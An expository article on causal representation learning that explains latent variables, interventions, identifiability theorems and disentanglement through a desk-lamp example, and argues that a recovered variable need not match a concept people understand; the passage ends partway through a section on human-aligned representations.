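# Does causally structured representation learning make neural networks easier to interpret?

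## Causal representation learning and what it means to interpret a network

Causal representation learning (CRL) trains neural networks to find the variables that produced raw data, such as photographs or measurements of gene activity. Many CRL methods also estimate which of those variables influence which others. When the data include enough suitable interventions and a method's assumptions hold, CRL can recover variables that match real causes, though most demonstrations use simulated data. There is still little evidence that people understand the resulting networks better, and these networks have predicted better under new conditions in some tests but not in others.

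### Latent variables, encoders and decoders

Suppose an experimenter takes thousands of photographs of a desk lamp in an otherwise dark room, using one dial to vary its brightness and another to vary its angle. Each photograph consists of perhaps a million pixel values, but only the lamp's brightness and angle change between photographs. If a program receives only the photographs, brightness and angle are latent variables, meaning that they help produce the data but are not recorded in it.

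The mixing function is the process that turns the latent variables into data, here the optics of the lamp, the room and the camera. In *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) write this process as X = g(S), where g is the mixing function, S is the few latent variables and X is the many observed values. They assume that two different values of S never give the same X. The lamp breaks this assumption at zero brightness, where every angle gives the same black picture, so no method could read the angle from it.

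A common kind of network for this problem has an encoder, which turns a photograph into a short list of numbers (the learned variables), and a decoder, which turns those numbers back into a photograph. Training adjusts both until the output resembles the input. This doesn't require the first number to be brightness and the second to be angle. The network could instead store their sum in one number and their difference in the other, because the decoder can learn to recover brightness and angle from those. A person who looked at either number would then see a mixture of the two properties. Most of the work in CRL goes into ruling out such mixtures.

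### Structural causal models and interventions

The two dials do not affect each other. Suppose that the experimenter now replaces the brightness dial with a dimmer on the hinge, so that tilting the lamp lowers the light. With the angle A in degrees and the brightness B in percent of the maximum, the lamp might follow two rules:

A := U_A

B := 100 − 0.5 · A + U_B

Here U_A is the experimenter's choice of tilt and U_B is a small fluctuation in the power supply. The two lines form a structural causal model, in which each variable is determined by its direct causes and some noise. The general form is S_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i), where PA_i (for "parents") are the direct causes of S_i. The sign ":=" means that the right side determines the left, and not the reverse. Drawn as a graph, this example has one arrow, from angle to brightness. Researchers usually assume that the arrows form no loops and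 that the noise terms are independent of one another.

An intervention changes how one or more variables come about. If the experimenter unplugs the dimmer and fixes the light at 80 percent, the second rule becomes B := 80 and the arrow disappears. This is a hard intervention, which cuts a variable off from its causes. If the experimenter instead fits a weaker dimmer, so that B := 100 − 0.2 · A + U_B, the intervention is soft, because the arrow stays and only the dependence changes. Definitions of a hard intervention differ slightly. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) describes it as setting the variable to a constant, while *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) allows the variable to keep varying at random, as long as it no longer depends on its former causes.

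Interventions distinguish causes from mere correlations. While the first dimmer is working, a brightness of 80 percent suggests an angle near 40 degrees. Once the experimenter sets the brightness to 80 percent by hand, it no longer gives any information about the angle. In the usual notation, with A for angle and B for brightness, p(A | B = 80) differs from p(A), whereas p(A | do(B = 80)) equals p(A). The angle does affect the brightness, so setting the angle to 40 degrees gives a brightness of about 80 percent.

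Photographs taken under one fixed condition, such as the original dimmer, make up one environment. The weaker dimmer supplies a second and the unplugged lamp a third. CRL methods compare environments, or pairs of observations, to find out which learned variables stay put when something else changes. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, give a general formula for this. Training minimises

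L_task + λ · Ω

where L_task measures how well the network does its task, for instance reproducing photographs, Ω is a penalty on learned variables that lack the desired structure, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. What makes a method causal, in their account, is the choice of Ω. Given photographs from before and after an intervention on brightness, Ω can penalise any change in the learned angle, because brightness does not influence angle. After an intervention on the angle, Ω has to leave the learned brightness free to move, because brightness lies downstream.

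Other causal penalties favour graphs with few arrows, or let the expected distribution of the latent variables depend on the environment. Li and colleagues paired several penalties with different training tasks on CausalVerse, a benchmark for CRL, and found that the benefit of a causal penalty depended strongly on the task. The problem of identifiability is whether the data and assumptions together determine the latent variables, apart from some stated ambiguity.

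### Disentanglement and explanation after training

CRL grew partly out of work on disentangled representations, in which each learned variable tracks one factor that produced the data. Disentanglement methods usually assume that the factors vary independently. Schölkopf and colleagues treat independence as the special case in which the causal graph has no arrows. The lamp with two free dials fits that case, unlike the lamp with the dimmer.

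On the second lamp, a method that assumes independent variables can learn the wrong ones. The angle A and the fluctuation U_B are independent, and a decoder can produce each photograph from these two alone. A network could therefore satisfy the assumption with one variable for the angle and another for how far the brightness departs from what the dimmer alone would give, without having a variable for brightness itself. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen call this way of writing a causal model, in terms of its noise alone, the "reduced form". It yields the same distribution of data as the full model but offers no natural way to intervene on brightness.

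The word "disentanglement" has also changed meaning. As Moran and Aragam recount, it first referred to finding independent factors. Independence turned out to be too weak to identify the true factors, so researchers moved to a definition based on recovery, which requires each learned variable to be an invertible function of exactly one true variable, in any order. Under this definition, a network can disentangle the angle and brightness of the dimmer lamp even though the two are correlated.

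A representation can capture a lamp's angle and brightness without containing a causal arrow between them. The joint distribution of angle and brightness factorises equally well as p(A) · p(B | A) and as p(B) · p(A | B), so perfect knowledge of both variables in a single environment does not in general show whether tilting dims the lamp or dimming tilts it. Learning the causal graph as well generally requires interventions, other changes of environment or stronger assumptions.

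A much larger body of work tries to explain networks after training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys one branch of it, mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. Researchers extract features from the network's internal activity, trace the circuits that connect them, and intervene on parts of the network to check their role. In the lamp example, they might take a network trained only to judge whether there is enough light to read by, and search its internal numbers for information about the angle. CRL would instead train a different network, with a place reserved for the angle from the start.

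Moran and Aragam argue for building causal structure into the network, because an explanation devised afterwards may misdescribe what the network computes. They cite a proof that many explanation methods do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. Their argument is persuasive when researchers can collect the right data and choose the network. It helps less with a large model already in use, where explanation after training has the advantage. The two approaches also overlap, since Barez and colleagues include methods that simplify a network during training, for example by keeping most of its connections at zero.

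### What the 2021 programme proposed

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* set the field's agenda. Causality researchers had mostly taken the variables as given and asked how they were connected, while machine learning models learned their own variables from images and text but captured only the statistical relations between them. Schölkopf and colleagues proposed placing a structural causal model inside a larger network and learning both together.

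In one version of the design, the encoder turns an image into the noise terms, a middle part computes the causal variables from them, and the decoder draws the image from those variables. For the dimmer lamp, the encoder would output U_A and U_B, and the middle part would compute the angle and then the brightness. A user could replace the rule for brightness with a constant and get a picture of the lamp with its dimmer disconnected. If nobody knows the graph in advance, a simpler network may merge the middle part into the decoder, where users can no longer see the causal structure.

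Two assumptions were meant to guide the learning. The first is that a system consists of separate mechanisms, so changing one leaves the others as they were. The second is that a small change in conditions usually affects only a few of these mechanisms. The paper illustrates the second with a moving finger that makes a cube fall. Two objects change position, but a great many pixels change. Similarly, a weaker dimmer changes one rule of the lamp but the value of nearly every pixel. A method can therefore look for variables in which changes between environments appear small and local.

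Schölkopf and colleagues expected mainly practical benefits. Networks would cope better with changed conditions, need fewer examples because they could reuse their parts across tasks, and support planning by predicting the results of actions. Human understanding had a smaller role. They mentioned in passing that a meaningful representation might be "explainable", along with "robust" and "fair". In a table comparing types of model, they put a question mark for structural causal models in the column on physical insight. They also asked for compelling evidence that causal representations beat purely statistical ones on real-world tasks, which shows that much of the programme was still a forecast.

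Interpretability has since become a central concern. Moran and Aragam name it as one of three principles of CRL, along with flexibility and transferability. They expect it to come from sparse connections, which keep a model simple, and from causal graphs, which let a reader think of each latent variable as something one could change.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

The word covers at least three claims about a learned variable, and each calls for its own kind of study.

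The first claim is that the variable matches a real cause. In the lamp network, one number would change with the angle but not with the brightness. To test this, researchers need the true values, which they have in a simulation or an apparatus whose settings they control and record. They can then compare true and learned values across many photographs without relying on human interpretation. For gene activity, the true latent variables are unknown, so researchers have to make indirect comparisons with what biologists already know.

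Even when a learned variable perfectly matches a real cause, its numerical values can differ between training runs. The learned angle might read −1.7 at 40 degrees after one round of training and 12 after another. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) points out that in models with continuous latent variables the numbers carry no stable meaning, even when the model is identifiable. What counts as the real cause is also a choice, since one could describe the lamp's brightness by the voltage at the bulb or by the light that reaches the table. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) accordingly treats "ground-truth" variables as reference points for stating which distinctions a method can recover, not as the one correct list of concepts.

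A second claim is that a person can say what the variable means and predict what changing it will do. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, picture a user who adjusts a factor with a familiar name and watches the learned variables. If one of them responds in a simple way, the user can give it the same name. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) formalizes the predictive part. If a person translates the input into their own terms and predicts from there, their answer should match the model's output translated into the same terms.

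Only a study with people can establish whether they understand a learned variable. Participants might see photographs beside the variable's values, name the variable, and then choose the picture that should result from raising it. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) similarly distinguishes a model's formal properties, which mathematics can settle once the premises are fixed, from claims about what users can predict, which user studies can refute. A variable can match a real cause well and still fail this test. People might also use the word "gloom" for a variable that corresponds to no single cause but mixes low light with a steep tilt, and predict pictures from it quite well.

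The third claim is that changing the variable has the predicted effect. The dimmer lamp shows how this claim can be false even when the network has recovered both variables. Suppose a user raises the learned angle and changes nothing else. A network without an arrow from angle to brightness draws a lamp that is tilted further but just as bright, which is correct only if the dimmer is unplugged. A network with the correct arrow and rule also lowers the light. The decoder's pictures show only how the network behaves. To learn whether the real lamp behaves the same way, researchers have to carry out the intervention on it, keep the results out of training, and compare them with the network's prediction.

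Out-of-distribution generalisation, meaning performance on conditions or combinations absent from training, is a separate claim from all three. Suppose the training photographs of the lamp with two dials sometimes show it bright and sometimes steeply tilted, but never both at once. A network may have clean variables for brightness and angle within that range and still draw the missing combination badly, because its decoder was never trained to produce it. Another network may handle the new pictures well even though nobody can interpret its internal numbers. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledged that bigger models with more data can often do well on tests of this kind in the short term, and hoped that causal structure would help where the training data were not varied enough. Five years later, Moran and Aragam still list how and when causal representations bring real gains under new conditions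 as an open problem.

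## What the identifiability theorems guarantee

Identifiability theorems give conditions under which mixtures, such as the sum and difference of the desk lamp's angle and brightness, no longer fit the data. Under most of these theorems, if two models meet the conditions and produce the same distribution of data, their latent variables agree, apart from an ambiguity that the theorem specifies. This result is about the exact distribution, which only unlimited data would reveal. It applies to any training method that fits a model that meets the conditions, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular method will find one.

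### Identifiability up to a class of transformations

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model with parameters θ identifiable if

P(θ₁) = P(θ₂) implies θ₁ = θ₂

where P(θ) is the distribution of the data under θ. They illustrate this with a coin. The share of heads in a long run of flips reveals an ordinary coin's probability of heads, so that model is identifiable. Suppose instead that a computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads whenever the number is positive. The share of heads now depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same results as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, however long the run.

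CRL cannot meet this strict definition. The photographs don't determine whether the angle is in degrees or radians, or which latent variable comes first. The theorems therefore allow some ambiguity, which Moran and Aragam describe with an indeterminacy set. Let X = g(Z) be the true model and let m be any invertible transformation of the latent variables. Then X = g(m⁻¹(m(Z))), so a rival model with latent variables m(Z) and mixing function g∘m⁻¹ yields the same data. The transformation m belongs to the indeterminacy set if both parts of the rival model satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Stronger assumptions leave fewer transformations in the set. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu et al., 2026) uses the same idea to express many existing theorems in one framework. If every transformation in the indeterminacy set belongs to some group 𝔊, the model is identifiable up to 𝔊.

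Three classes of transformation matter most. With Z for the true variables and Ẑ for the learned ones, elementwise recovery means

Ẑ_j = ψ_j(Z_π(j))

where π reorders the variables and each ψ_j is an invertible function of a single variable. This is the recovery-based definition of disentanglement, written as a formula.

Affine recovery means

Ẑ = M·Z + b

where M is an invertible matrix and b a list of constants. This excludes curved distortions but still permits sums and differences. Affine recovery is often a halfway stage in a proof, because methods for linear problems can then finish the job.

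Block recovery divides the variables into groups B₁, B₂ and so on, and means

Ẑ_B(k) = Ψ_k(Z_B(π(k)))

where each Ψ_k is an invertible function of a whole group. If the camera also moves sideways and up and down, a method might separate the lamp's two variables from the camera's two without separating angle from brightness. Li and colleagues call this weaker goal often more realistic, and researchers have tested a 2026 block-recovery theorem on a robot.

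### Why one environment is not enough

Let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so a scatter plot of many samples is a round cloud. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

W₁ = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2

W₂ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2

These variables are also independent and normal with variance 1. Since the cloud looks the same from every direction, no method can determine from the data whether Z or W is the original pair. Statisticians have called this the factor rotation problem for decades. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that many deep generative models reintroduce it by starting from Gaussian latent variables.

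Suppose a second environment raises the variance of Z₁ to 4. The covariance of the rotated variables becomes

Cov(W₁, W₂) = (Var Z₁ − Var Z₂)/2 = (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5

and the cloud stretches into an ellipse along the first original axis. For a rotation by any angle θ the covariance is 1.5·sin 2θ, which is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees. If the true variables are independent in both environments, only the original axes fit, up to order and sign.

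The second environment would not have been enough if the latent variables could influence each other. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one latent variable affects the other through Z₁ := −Z₂ + ε₁, and the observed values are X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂ and X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂. The second environment cuts the variance of Z₂ from 1 to 1/4. Substituting the first rule into the other two gives X₁ = −2ε₁ + 4Z₂ and X₂ = 2ε₁ − 3Z₂. A model with ε₁ and Z₂ as its latent variables, and no causal arrow between them, therefore matches the data in both environments. The same substitution allowed a network to describe the dimmer lamp without a variable for its brightness.

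Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers linearly mixed latent variables up to order and scale when they are independent and not Gaussian. It relies on the fact that rotating such variables changes their joint distribution. For example, two uniform variables fill a square, and turning it by 45 degrees gives a diamond, so the rotation can be detected from the data.

With nonlinear mixing, independence is too weak whatever the distributions are. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the argument to a construction that Darmois published in 1952 and that Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised slightly in 1999. Take the lamp with two free dials, and let T be the sum of angle and brightness on suitable scales. For each photograph, find the percentile R of its angle among all photographs with the same total:

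R(a, t) = P(A < a | T = t)

At every value of T the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 1, so R is independent of T. Together T and R still determine the angle and brightness, so a decoder can draw every photograph from them. We can also stretch the scales of T and R to give them exactly the distributions that the angle and brightness had, but each variable will still mix the angle and brightness. Many other mixtures would have worked in place of T. As *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) notes, independence alone would even let us count any single observed variable as a true component, which is absurd.

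*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) applied this result to disentanglement. Its theorem covers any two or more independent latent variables with a density p(z) = ∏ p(z_i). For any such z, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same joint distribution as z, yet ∂f_i/∂z_j is nonzero almost everywhere for every i and j, so each variable in f(z) depends on every variable in z. A method that receives only images cannot determine whether z or f(z) produced them, and a representation that disentangles one entangles the other.

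The theorem rules out unsupervised disentanglement without assumptions about both the model and the data. A method may still succeed on a particular data set if it can exploit structure in that data. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks, combining six methods and six strengths of regularisation with 50 random starts on seven image data sets. The random start and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good networks without the true labels. These were small models from 2017 and 2018 that all encouraged independence in some form. Later work changed the assumptions. Moran and Aragam report a 2022 proof by Kivva and colleagues that elementwise recovery is possible without labels when the latent variables form distinct Gaussian clusters and the mixing function consists of flat pieces.

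### Time order, labels, pairs and sparsity

Darmois's construction treats the photographs as separate draws in no particular order. In a video of the lamp with two dials, the present angle is independent of the brightness now, one second ago and two seconds ago. The present values of T and R are also independent of each other, but the present value of T generally depends on earlier values of R, because the angle contributes to both and changes gradually. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that independent components can be identified, up to order and a monotonic rescaling, if each component's dependence on its own past is strong enough and not Gaussian.

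Another kind of proof uses distributions that change between known segments of a recording. It shows why extra environments help even when the mixing function is an arbitrary smooth curve. Suppose that in segment τ each component s_i has the log density

log p_τ(s_i) = b_i(s_i) + λ_τ,i · q_i(s_i)

where only the weight λ changes from segment to segment. For a normal variable with changing variance, q_i is the square. The log density of an observation is the sum of these terms plus a term for how much the mixing function stretches space at that point. The stretching term is hard to handle, but it is the same in every segment, so subtracting segment 0 from segment τ removes it. If a second model, marked with tildes, fits all the segments as well, then

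Σ α_τ,i · q_i(s_i) = Σ α̃_τ,i · q̃_i(s̃_i), with α_τ,i = λ_τ,i − λ_0,i

Each segment gives one such equation, and the equations are linear in the q terms. If there are more segments than components, and the segments vary enough, the q terms of one model must be a linear transformation of the other's. This reduces an arbitrary nonlinear distortion to a matrix, which linear ICA can remove if the components are also independent over the whole recording. The function q_i remains unknown. If only the variances change, the method recovers the square of each variable but not its sign. Yi and colleagues find that several proofs in CRL also rely on differences of log densities between conditions.

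Any recorded label, such as the patient in a medical study or the country in a survey, can serve as the segment number if the distributions change with it. Recent results extend this approach to latent variables that cause one another. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) allows influences both within a time step and from one step to the next. If the relations within a step vary enough, only certain neighbouring variables remain mixed, and variation in the relations across steps helps to separate them. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes another 2026 result, for linear Gaussian variables whose causal strengths vary with an observed context. That result guarantees recovery up to order and scale but requires a reference condition in which the causal influences vanish. For the dimmer lamp, this would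 be an environment with the dimmer disconnected.

Paired views, such as photographs from before and after a change of brightness alone, offer more direct evidence. A learned variable that always has the same value for both photographs cannot depend on brightness. If each pair shares two variables, such as the lamp's angle and the camera's height, both pass this test, as does any mixture of them. One kind of pair therefore gives only block recovery, but adding pairs that share different variables can separate the variables in the block. Paired data are easy to make in a simulator. Squires and colleagues regard unpaired data as more realistic in biology, where sequencing normally destroys the cell, so nobody can measure it again after a perturbation.

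Sparse mechanisms help because mixing the latent variables usually adds connections. An anchor feature is an observed value that depends on only one latent variable. If one pixel shows an indicator light that follows only the brightness dial, most rotations of the latent variables would make that pixel depend on two of them, violating the assumption. The subset condition is a weaker requirement: for any two latent variables, each affects some observed value that the other does not. Photographs of the desk lamp fail it because in a dark room every pixel that responds to the angle also responds to the brightness. Other proofs assume few causal arrows from one time step to the next. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) restricts the mixing function by requiring the latent variables to act on the data in perpendicular directions. According to Moran and Aragam, this eliminates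 certain classes of false solutions.

### One perfect intervention per latent variable

Squires and colleagues worked out how many interventions a researcher needs when everything is linear. In environment k, the d latent variables and the observed values follow

Z = A_k·Z + Ω_k^(1/2)·ε and X = G·Z

where A_k holds the strengths of the causal arrows, Ω_k the noise variances and ε independent noise. The mixing matrix G stays the same in every environment and loses no information. Environment 0 is undisturbed, and each of the others contains an intervention on a single latent variable. A perfect intervention is a hard one that lets its target vary at random.

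With one perfect intervention on each latent variable, the covariances of the observed data determine the causal graph, the arrow strengths and the mixing matrix, up to a renumbering of the latent variables and a convention for their scales. The covariances also determine which latent variable each intervention changed, so the targets needn't be known in advance. With fewer perfect interventions than latent variables, there are systems that no method can recover. Soft interventions on every latent variable show only which variables are upstream of which others. The theorem behind the discrepancy-VAE, a model of gene perturbations, leaves a similar ambiguity.

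The proof uses the precision matrix Θ, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix. This matrix is a sum with one term per latent variable, and each term depends only on that variable's own rule. An intervention on variable i therefore replaces a single term:

Θ_k − Θ_0 = r′_i·r′_iᵀ − r_i·r_iᵀ

Here the vector r_i encodes the old rule and r′_i the new one. If the variable has no causes, both vectors point in the same direction, so the difference involves only that direction and has rank 1. Otherwise the difference has rank 2. As a small example, we can use the dimmer lamp, measuring angle (A) and brightness (B) from their averages and choosing units so that B := −0.5·A + noise, with a noise variance of 1 for both variables. Semicolons separate the rows of each matrix.

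| Environment | Precision matrix | Change from the undisturbed lamp | Rank of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | [1.25, 0.5; 0.5, 1] | none | 0 |
| Variance of the angle cut to 1/4 | [4.25, 0.5; 0.5, 1] | [3, 0; 0, 0] | 1 |
| Dimmer disconnected, variance of the brightness set to 1/4 | [1, 0; 0, 4] | [−0.25, −0.5; −0.5, 3] | 2 |

Linear mixing multiplies each difference by a matrix on both sides, which leaves its rank unchanged. A researcher with only the mixed data can therefore tell that the second environment changed a variable without causes. The rank-1 difference also gives the direction in the data from which to read the angle. The algorithm removes that direction and looks for differences that are now rank 1 because all the causes of their targets are already known. Repeating this gives the causal order. A perfect intervention on variable i cuts it off from its causes,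 so the vector r′_i no longer contains them and can be used to read variable i alone. After a soft intervention, both vectors still contain the causes, so variable i remains mixed with them.

For a cell treated with small molecules, the theorem would require each molecule to disrupt a single cellular mechanism completely. Squires and colleagues do not expect all molecules to do this and suggest keeping only the selective ones.

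### What the nonlinear theorems assume

According to Moran and Aragam, Buchholz and colleagues extended the linear theorem in 2023 to any smooth mixing function that maps different latent values to different data. Their proof still assumes that the latent variables are linear and Gaussian, and it still requires one perfect intervention on each. Theorems by von Kügelgen and colleagues in 2023 and Varıcı and colleagues in 2024 also allow nonlinear relationships among the latent variables, but require at least two perfect interventions on each variable. Two environments with interventions on the same variable share every other mechanism, which limits how the learned variables can differ between them. The theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues assumes that researchers know which environments have interventions on the same variable.

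Theorems of this general kind typically combine these assumptions:

| Assumption | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Each intervention changes one latent variable | A drug affects several processes in a cell |
| Interventions are hard | RNA interference weakens a gene's activity without cutting it off from its causes |
| Each variable has a pair of different interventions | An experiment includes only one drug per target |
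| The mechanisms differ at almost every value | A new dimmer changes the lamp only at steep angles |
| Samples within an environment are independent | A researcher treats successive video frames as separate photographs |
| The number of latent variables is known | A curtain that nobody noticed also changes the light |
| The data determine the latent variables exactly, without noise | The lamp is off, or the camera produces grainy pictures |

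The assumptions about interventions are hard to check because the targets are latent. The number of latent variables is easier to find in the linear case without noise, where it equals the rank of the covariance matrix. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that when there is noise, even perfect knowledge of the mixing function does not give the exact latent values behind a particular observation.

*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) removes the first three assumptions together. Interventions may be soft, may change several variables at once and may have unknown targets. But the theorem requires many varied environments, and the latent variables must follow rules with additive Gaussian noise or a related form. For n latent variables with e pairs of neighbours in their dependence network, one condition alone requires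 2n + e + 1 sufficiently different environments. Ten variables with fifteen such pairs would need at least 36 environments, compared with eleven in the linear theorem.

The proof works out the direction of the causal arrows by starting with the variables that have no effects. If such a variable has Gaussian noise, the log density is a quadratic function of it, so certain third derivatives vanish. This property identifies the variables at the end of the graph, and removing them repeatedly reveals the rest of the graph. The variables remain slightly ambiguous, though, because each may stay mixed with any of its direct causes that also directly causes all of the variable's effects. In the dimmer lamp, brightness has no effects, so the angle meets this condition. A method could therefore learn the arrow from angle to brightness correctly and still have a "brightness" variable that mixes in the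 angle.

### Fewer environments, finite samples and discrete variables

The linear theorem's minimum of one intervention per variable applies only when each intervention has a single target. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) allows several unknown targets at once. For every two latent variables, it requires one environment that changes the first but not the second, and another that does the reverse. Ten environments are enough for up to 252 variables, because there are 252 ways to choose five environments from ten and each variable can be a target in a different set of five. The required number of environments grows only logarithmically with the number of variables, and no method could improve on that rate even if it observed the variables directly.

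The interventions hold each target constant, so the observed data lose one dimension per target. Comparing the dimensions that remain in different environments reveals which variables each intervention fixed. The method also needs two noise settings, and the variance of each latent variable must change by a different ratio between them. These changes play a similar role to the change of variance that revealed the axes in the rotation example. The result relaxes the requirements on the number of environments and their targets, but still assumes linear mixing, hard interventions and no measurement noise.

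Lee and colleagues also prove that their estimates of the graph, the mixing matrix and the targets are reliable with finite samples. The only earlier error bound they know of, by Acartürk and colleagues in 2024, shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4) for n samples, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. Simulations by Squires and colleagues suggest how large the samples may have to be. For random systems with five latent variables, errors fell steadily as the sample grew from 2,500 to 250,000. For a system whose parameters came from an experiment on 90,000 lung cancer cells, they simulated between 1 million and 100 million samples, far more than the experiment provided.

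*Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) addresses both measurement noise and limited samples. It estimates the latent variables and the mixing matrix, but users must supply the causal graph and the intervention targets, which most identifiability theorems treat as unknown. The method is therefore most useful when scientists already know the causal structure and want better estimates of the variables.

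*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* removes the need for interventions and multiple environments, and permits noisy, nonlinear measurements. Its latent variables take only a few values, such as whether a student has mastered a skill. Restricting a variable to 0 and 1 rules out the continuous rotations and rescalings that make latent variables ambiguous in other models. Each observed value must also depend on a limited set of latent variables, as when a test question requires only two of ten skills. Under further conditions, the distribution of the data then determines the latent variables up to their order, except for a negligible set of parameter values.

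The paper also presents the causal graph as identifiable from the same data, but it guarantees only that the estimation procedure recovers a class of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. With only two dependent skills, as with the lamp's angle and brightness in a single environment, the procedure can't determine which one affects the other.

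## Why a recovered variable need not be one a person understands

People may not understand the variables that a network recovers, even when every assumption of an identifiability theorem holds. Moran and Aragam argue that these theorems help interpretability by removing ambiguity. Without identifiability, an explanation of what a variable means in one model may be false of another model that fits the data equally well. They therefore distinguish generation, which requires only the right distribution of data, from understanding, which requires the right latent variables and mixing function.

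Moran and Aragam don't claim that identifiability is enough to make a variable interpretable. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, gives well-defined factors that people often cannot interpret. Moran and Aragam suggest looking at what a variable affects. If a latent variable influences only genes with a shared function, researchers can name it after that function. Whether the result is a meaningful concept depends on the context and the person. Even "size" can refer to the size of an object, a computer file or a population.

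*Beyond the Black Box* (2025) puts the link more strongly, arguing that elementwise recovery gives interpretability a firmer foundation because the discovered concepts are then equivalent to the true latent variables. With Z for the true variables, Ẑ for the learned ones and H for a person's concepts, the full argument is:

1. Ẑ matches Z, variable by variable.
2. H matches Z, variable by variable.
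3. Therefore Ẑ matches H, variable by variable.

The theorems prove only line 1. In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) explicitly assume line 2, that people's concepts are the true causal variables, up to order and an invertible transformation of each. The lamp with two dials satisfies this assumption because the experimenter built one dial for angle and one for brightness. Simulated benchmarks usually satisfy it too, because their programmers start from named variables such as hue and position. Success on these benchmarks is therefore little evidence for line 2 in other settings.

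### Recovering a position without its axes

Suppose an object in a photograph can move sideways (x) and up or down (y), and a theorem guarantees recovery of the block (x, y). After training, the network returns

u = x + y

v = x − y

The guarantee holds, because x = (u + v)/2 and y = (u − v)/2. But neither control moves the object purely sideways:

| Change to the learned variables | Change in x | Change in y | Movement |
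|---|---|---|---|
| Raise u by 2 | +1 | +1 | Diagonally up and to the right |
| Raise v by 2 | +1 | −1 | Diagonally down and to the right |
| Raise u and v by 1 each | +1 | 0 | Right |

In the terms of Li and colleagues, the network has identified a causal module, the object's position, but not the individual variables in it. A user could probably learn to work with these two controls. Marconato and colleagues accept rotated, shifted or rescaled coordinates as understandable if a person can predict how they behave. However, the same theorem would also permit

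u = x

v = y + sin(10x)

Reading u still gives the sideways position exactly. But if a user raises u and holds v fixed, the object moves along a wave, because y = v − sin(10u). This pair satisfies block recovery just as well as the diagonal pair or x and y themselves. The variables in a block may also be largely unrelated. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a block contains nose shape and sky colour, so a change to the nose might alter the variables that a user reads as the sky.

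*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) tested block recovery on pictures of moving balls. Its decoder draws a separate image from each block of latent variables and adds the images together. In the best and median training runs, each block controlled exactly one ball, but the worst run failed. A decoder without the additive structure failed in all three cases. This shows which ball a block controls, but the guarantee does not determine the axes within the block.

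### A true variable with no familiar name

Elementwise recovery settles the axes, but people may still have no concept for the variable. Whitney (2016), in *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, imagines a model of stock prices whose best and most independent latent variable combines public opinion in the news, consumer confidence and the chance that the US central bank will raise interest rates. With invented weights, it might be

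L = 0.5 · N + 0.3 · C − 0.2 · F

where N is the tone of the news, C is consumer confidence and F is the expected chance of a rate rise, each on a suitable scale. If prices really respond to L, a theorem can guarantee its recovery up to rescaling. Suppose an analyst then sees L rise by 1. An increase of 2 in N would have this effect, and so would a decrease of 5 in F, so L alone doesn't tell the analyst which of the familiar quantities changed. Separate variables for news, confidence and interest rates would be easier to read, although in Whitney's example they describe the market's structure less well.

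This is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often such variables occur. Whitney expects fewer of them in images and sound, where people are good at working out what produced the data. Even there, causes may not match people's concepts. Marconato and colleagues point out that most people recognise a ripe apple by its redness and know nothing of the biological processes that made it look ripe. A colour-blind person may be unable to see a difference in wavelength that helped to produce the image.

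People's concepts can also be incomplete. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a "flatworlder" who navigates by distance to the North and South Poles, and expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. A traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both poles. Depth is a real variable that matters for navigation, but the flatworlder has no concept of it.

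### The person as a second observer

Marconato and colleagues include the person in their mathematical model. The true causes G produce an observation X, such as a photograph. The network turns X into learned variables M, and the person turns X into concepts H, which differ from person to person. For example, a doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" to follow an explanation that would mean nothing to a patient. In this model, interpretability depends on how M relates to H.

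Their definition of alignment starts with a simple case, in which the person directly understands some of the causes and each cause can change without affecting the others. A representation is aligned if each learned variable that is meant to be interpretable has the form

M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j)

where π(j) picks out one understood cause, N_j is independent noise and μ_j is a function that meets two conditions:

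- **No mixing:** if the chosen cause stays fixed, M_j does not respond to changes in the other causes.
- **Monotonicity:** as the chosen cause increases, the average value of M_j always rises or always falls.

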